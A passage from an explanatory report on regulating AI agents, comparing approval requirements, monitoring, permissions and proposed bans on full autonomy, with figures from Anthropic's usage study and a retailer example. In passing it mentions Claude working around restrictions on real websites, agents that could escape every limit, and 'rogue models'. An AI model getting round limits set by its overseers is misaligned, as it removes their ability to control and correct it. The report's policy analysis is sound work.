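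Governments have so far mostly offered guidance. Singapore's voluntary 2026 framework for agentic AI, from the agency IMDA, advises companies to limit risks before deployment, make particular people accountable, add technical controls and help users act responsibly. NIST, the American standards agency, has a voluntary framework for AI risk in general, on which ExxonMobil based its own. In February 2026 NIST began an initiative on standards for AI agents, including their security and how to identify them. A contract can make standards like these binding, for example if a payment company accepts only retailers whose agents have separate identities.

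The EU's AI Act is binding, but its duty of human oversight covers only high-risk systems and doesn't yet apply to most of them. OpenAI's policy for dangerous capabilities is a voluntary commitment, but the Act requires companies that make the most advanced models to have such a policy, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). Such a policy may make the underlying model safer, but it doesn't set limits for businesses that use the model, such as how large a refund a retailer's agent may pay.

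For most of its systems, the retailer itself decides how much autonomy to allow. Staufer and colleagues think voluntary reporting by developers is insufficient and that governments may need to require structured information. Requiring developers to document how to stop an agent would be a modest start. It would add little burden and help every buyer, whatever level of autonomy they chose.

### Whether the law should require approval or forbid full autonomy

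In February 2026, Anthropic argued against laws that would require people to approve every action an agent takes. Experienced Claude Code users seem to move from approving actions to monitoring them, so the company expects such a requirement to add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It wants rules to focus on whether people can monitor an agent and step in.

The same study found signs of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Anthropic says this is partly because approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. But the figures could also support the other side, because people may be least involved in the work where an agent is most likely to go wrong. Anthropic also acknowledges that the move to monitoring may be slower, or take a different form, in fields where output is harder to check than code.

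The evidence that people approve dangerous commands when they see too many prompts supports Anthropic's argument. But that argument is much weaker against a law that requires approval only for a few listed actions, such as refusing someone credit. Such a law would also be easier to enforce, because regulators can quickly check whether an approval step exists but would struggle to establish whether someone could have intervened at a particular time.

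In 2025 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argued that developers should not build fully autonomous agents, meaning systems that can write and run their own code beyond any limits set in advance. In their view, the risk to people grows as people give up control. One of their examples is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated a large Soviet missile attack and staff discovered the error by checking other warning systems.

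Mitchell and colleagues are concerned with what happens when people give up control over the same system. In Anthropic's data, Claude rated groups of tool calls from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Routine checks on the health of computer systems scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. These are different tasks, so the lower risk of the more autonomous one doesn't contradict Mitchell and colleagues. An agent that retrieves medical records would surely be more dangerous if nobody could restrict or stop it.

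Their claim is less convincing for small increases in autonomy. Replacing an inattentive approver with a good automated check makes the agent more autonomous but may reduce the risk. That doesn't weaken their case against full autonomy, because an agent that can escape every limit can escape the automated check too. Zheng and colleagues keep A5 as a possibility that needs much stronger justification. The retailer doesn't need A5 for anything it wants to do, so it could accept both Anthropic's argument and Mitchell's by letting the coding agent work without constant approval, inside limits that the agent can't change.

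### Evidence that the controls reduce harm

The best evidence concerns automated checks on single actions. Anthropic compared software with human approvers using staged commands, but it measured whether the control stopped something harmful.

The case for narrow permissions rests mostly on how they work. A coding agent that couldn't make folders public would not have exposed the gift card folder. But it might have found another way to publish the images, just as Claude worked around restrictions on real websites. OpenAI's 35-second figure measures how fast a control works, not how much harm it has prevented. There is even less evidence for levels and certificates. Zheng and colleagues describe decisions but not their outcomes, and Feng and colleagues propose a scheme for others to try.

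The retailer could run its own experiment by randomly choosing which product page changes need approval and comparing the rates of serious faults with and without it. If approval cut the rate from 1% to 0.5%, the retailer would need about 4,700 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even if all 20 of the coding agent's weekly tasks were product page changes, collecting them would take nine years. Five hundred retailers of the same size could collect as many in a week if they agreed on what counts as a serious fault and shared their records.
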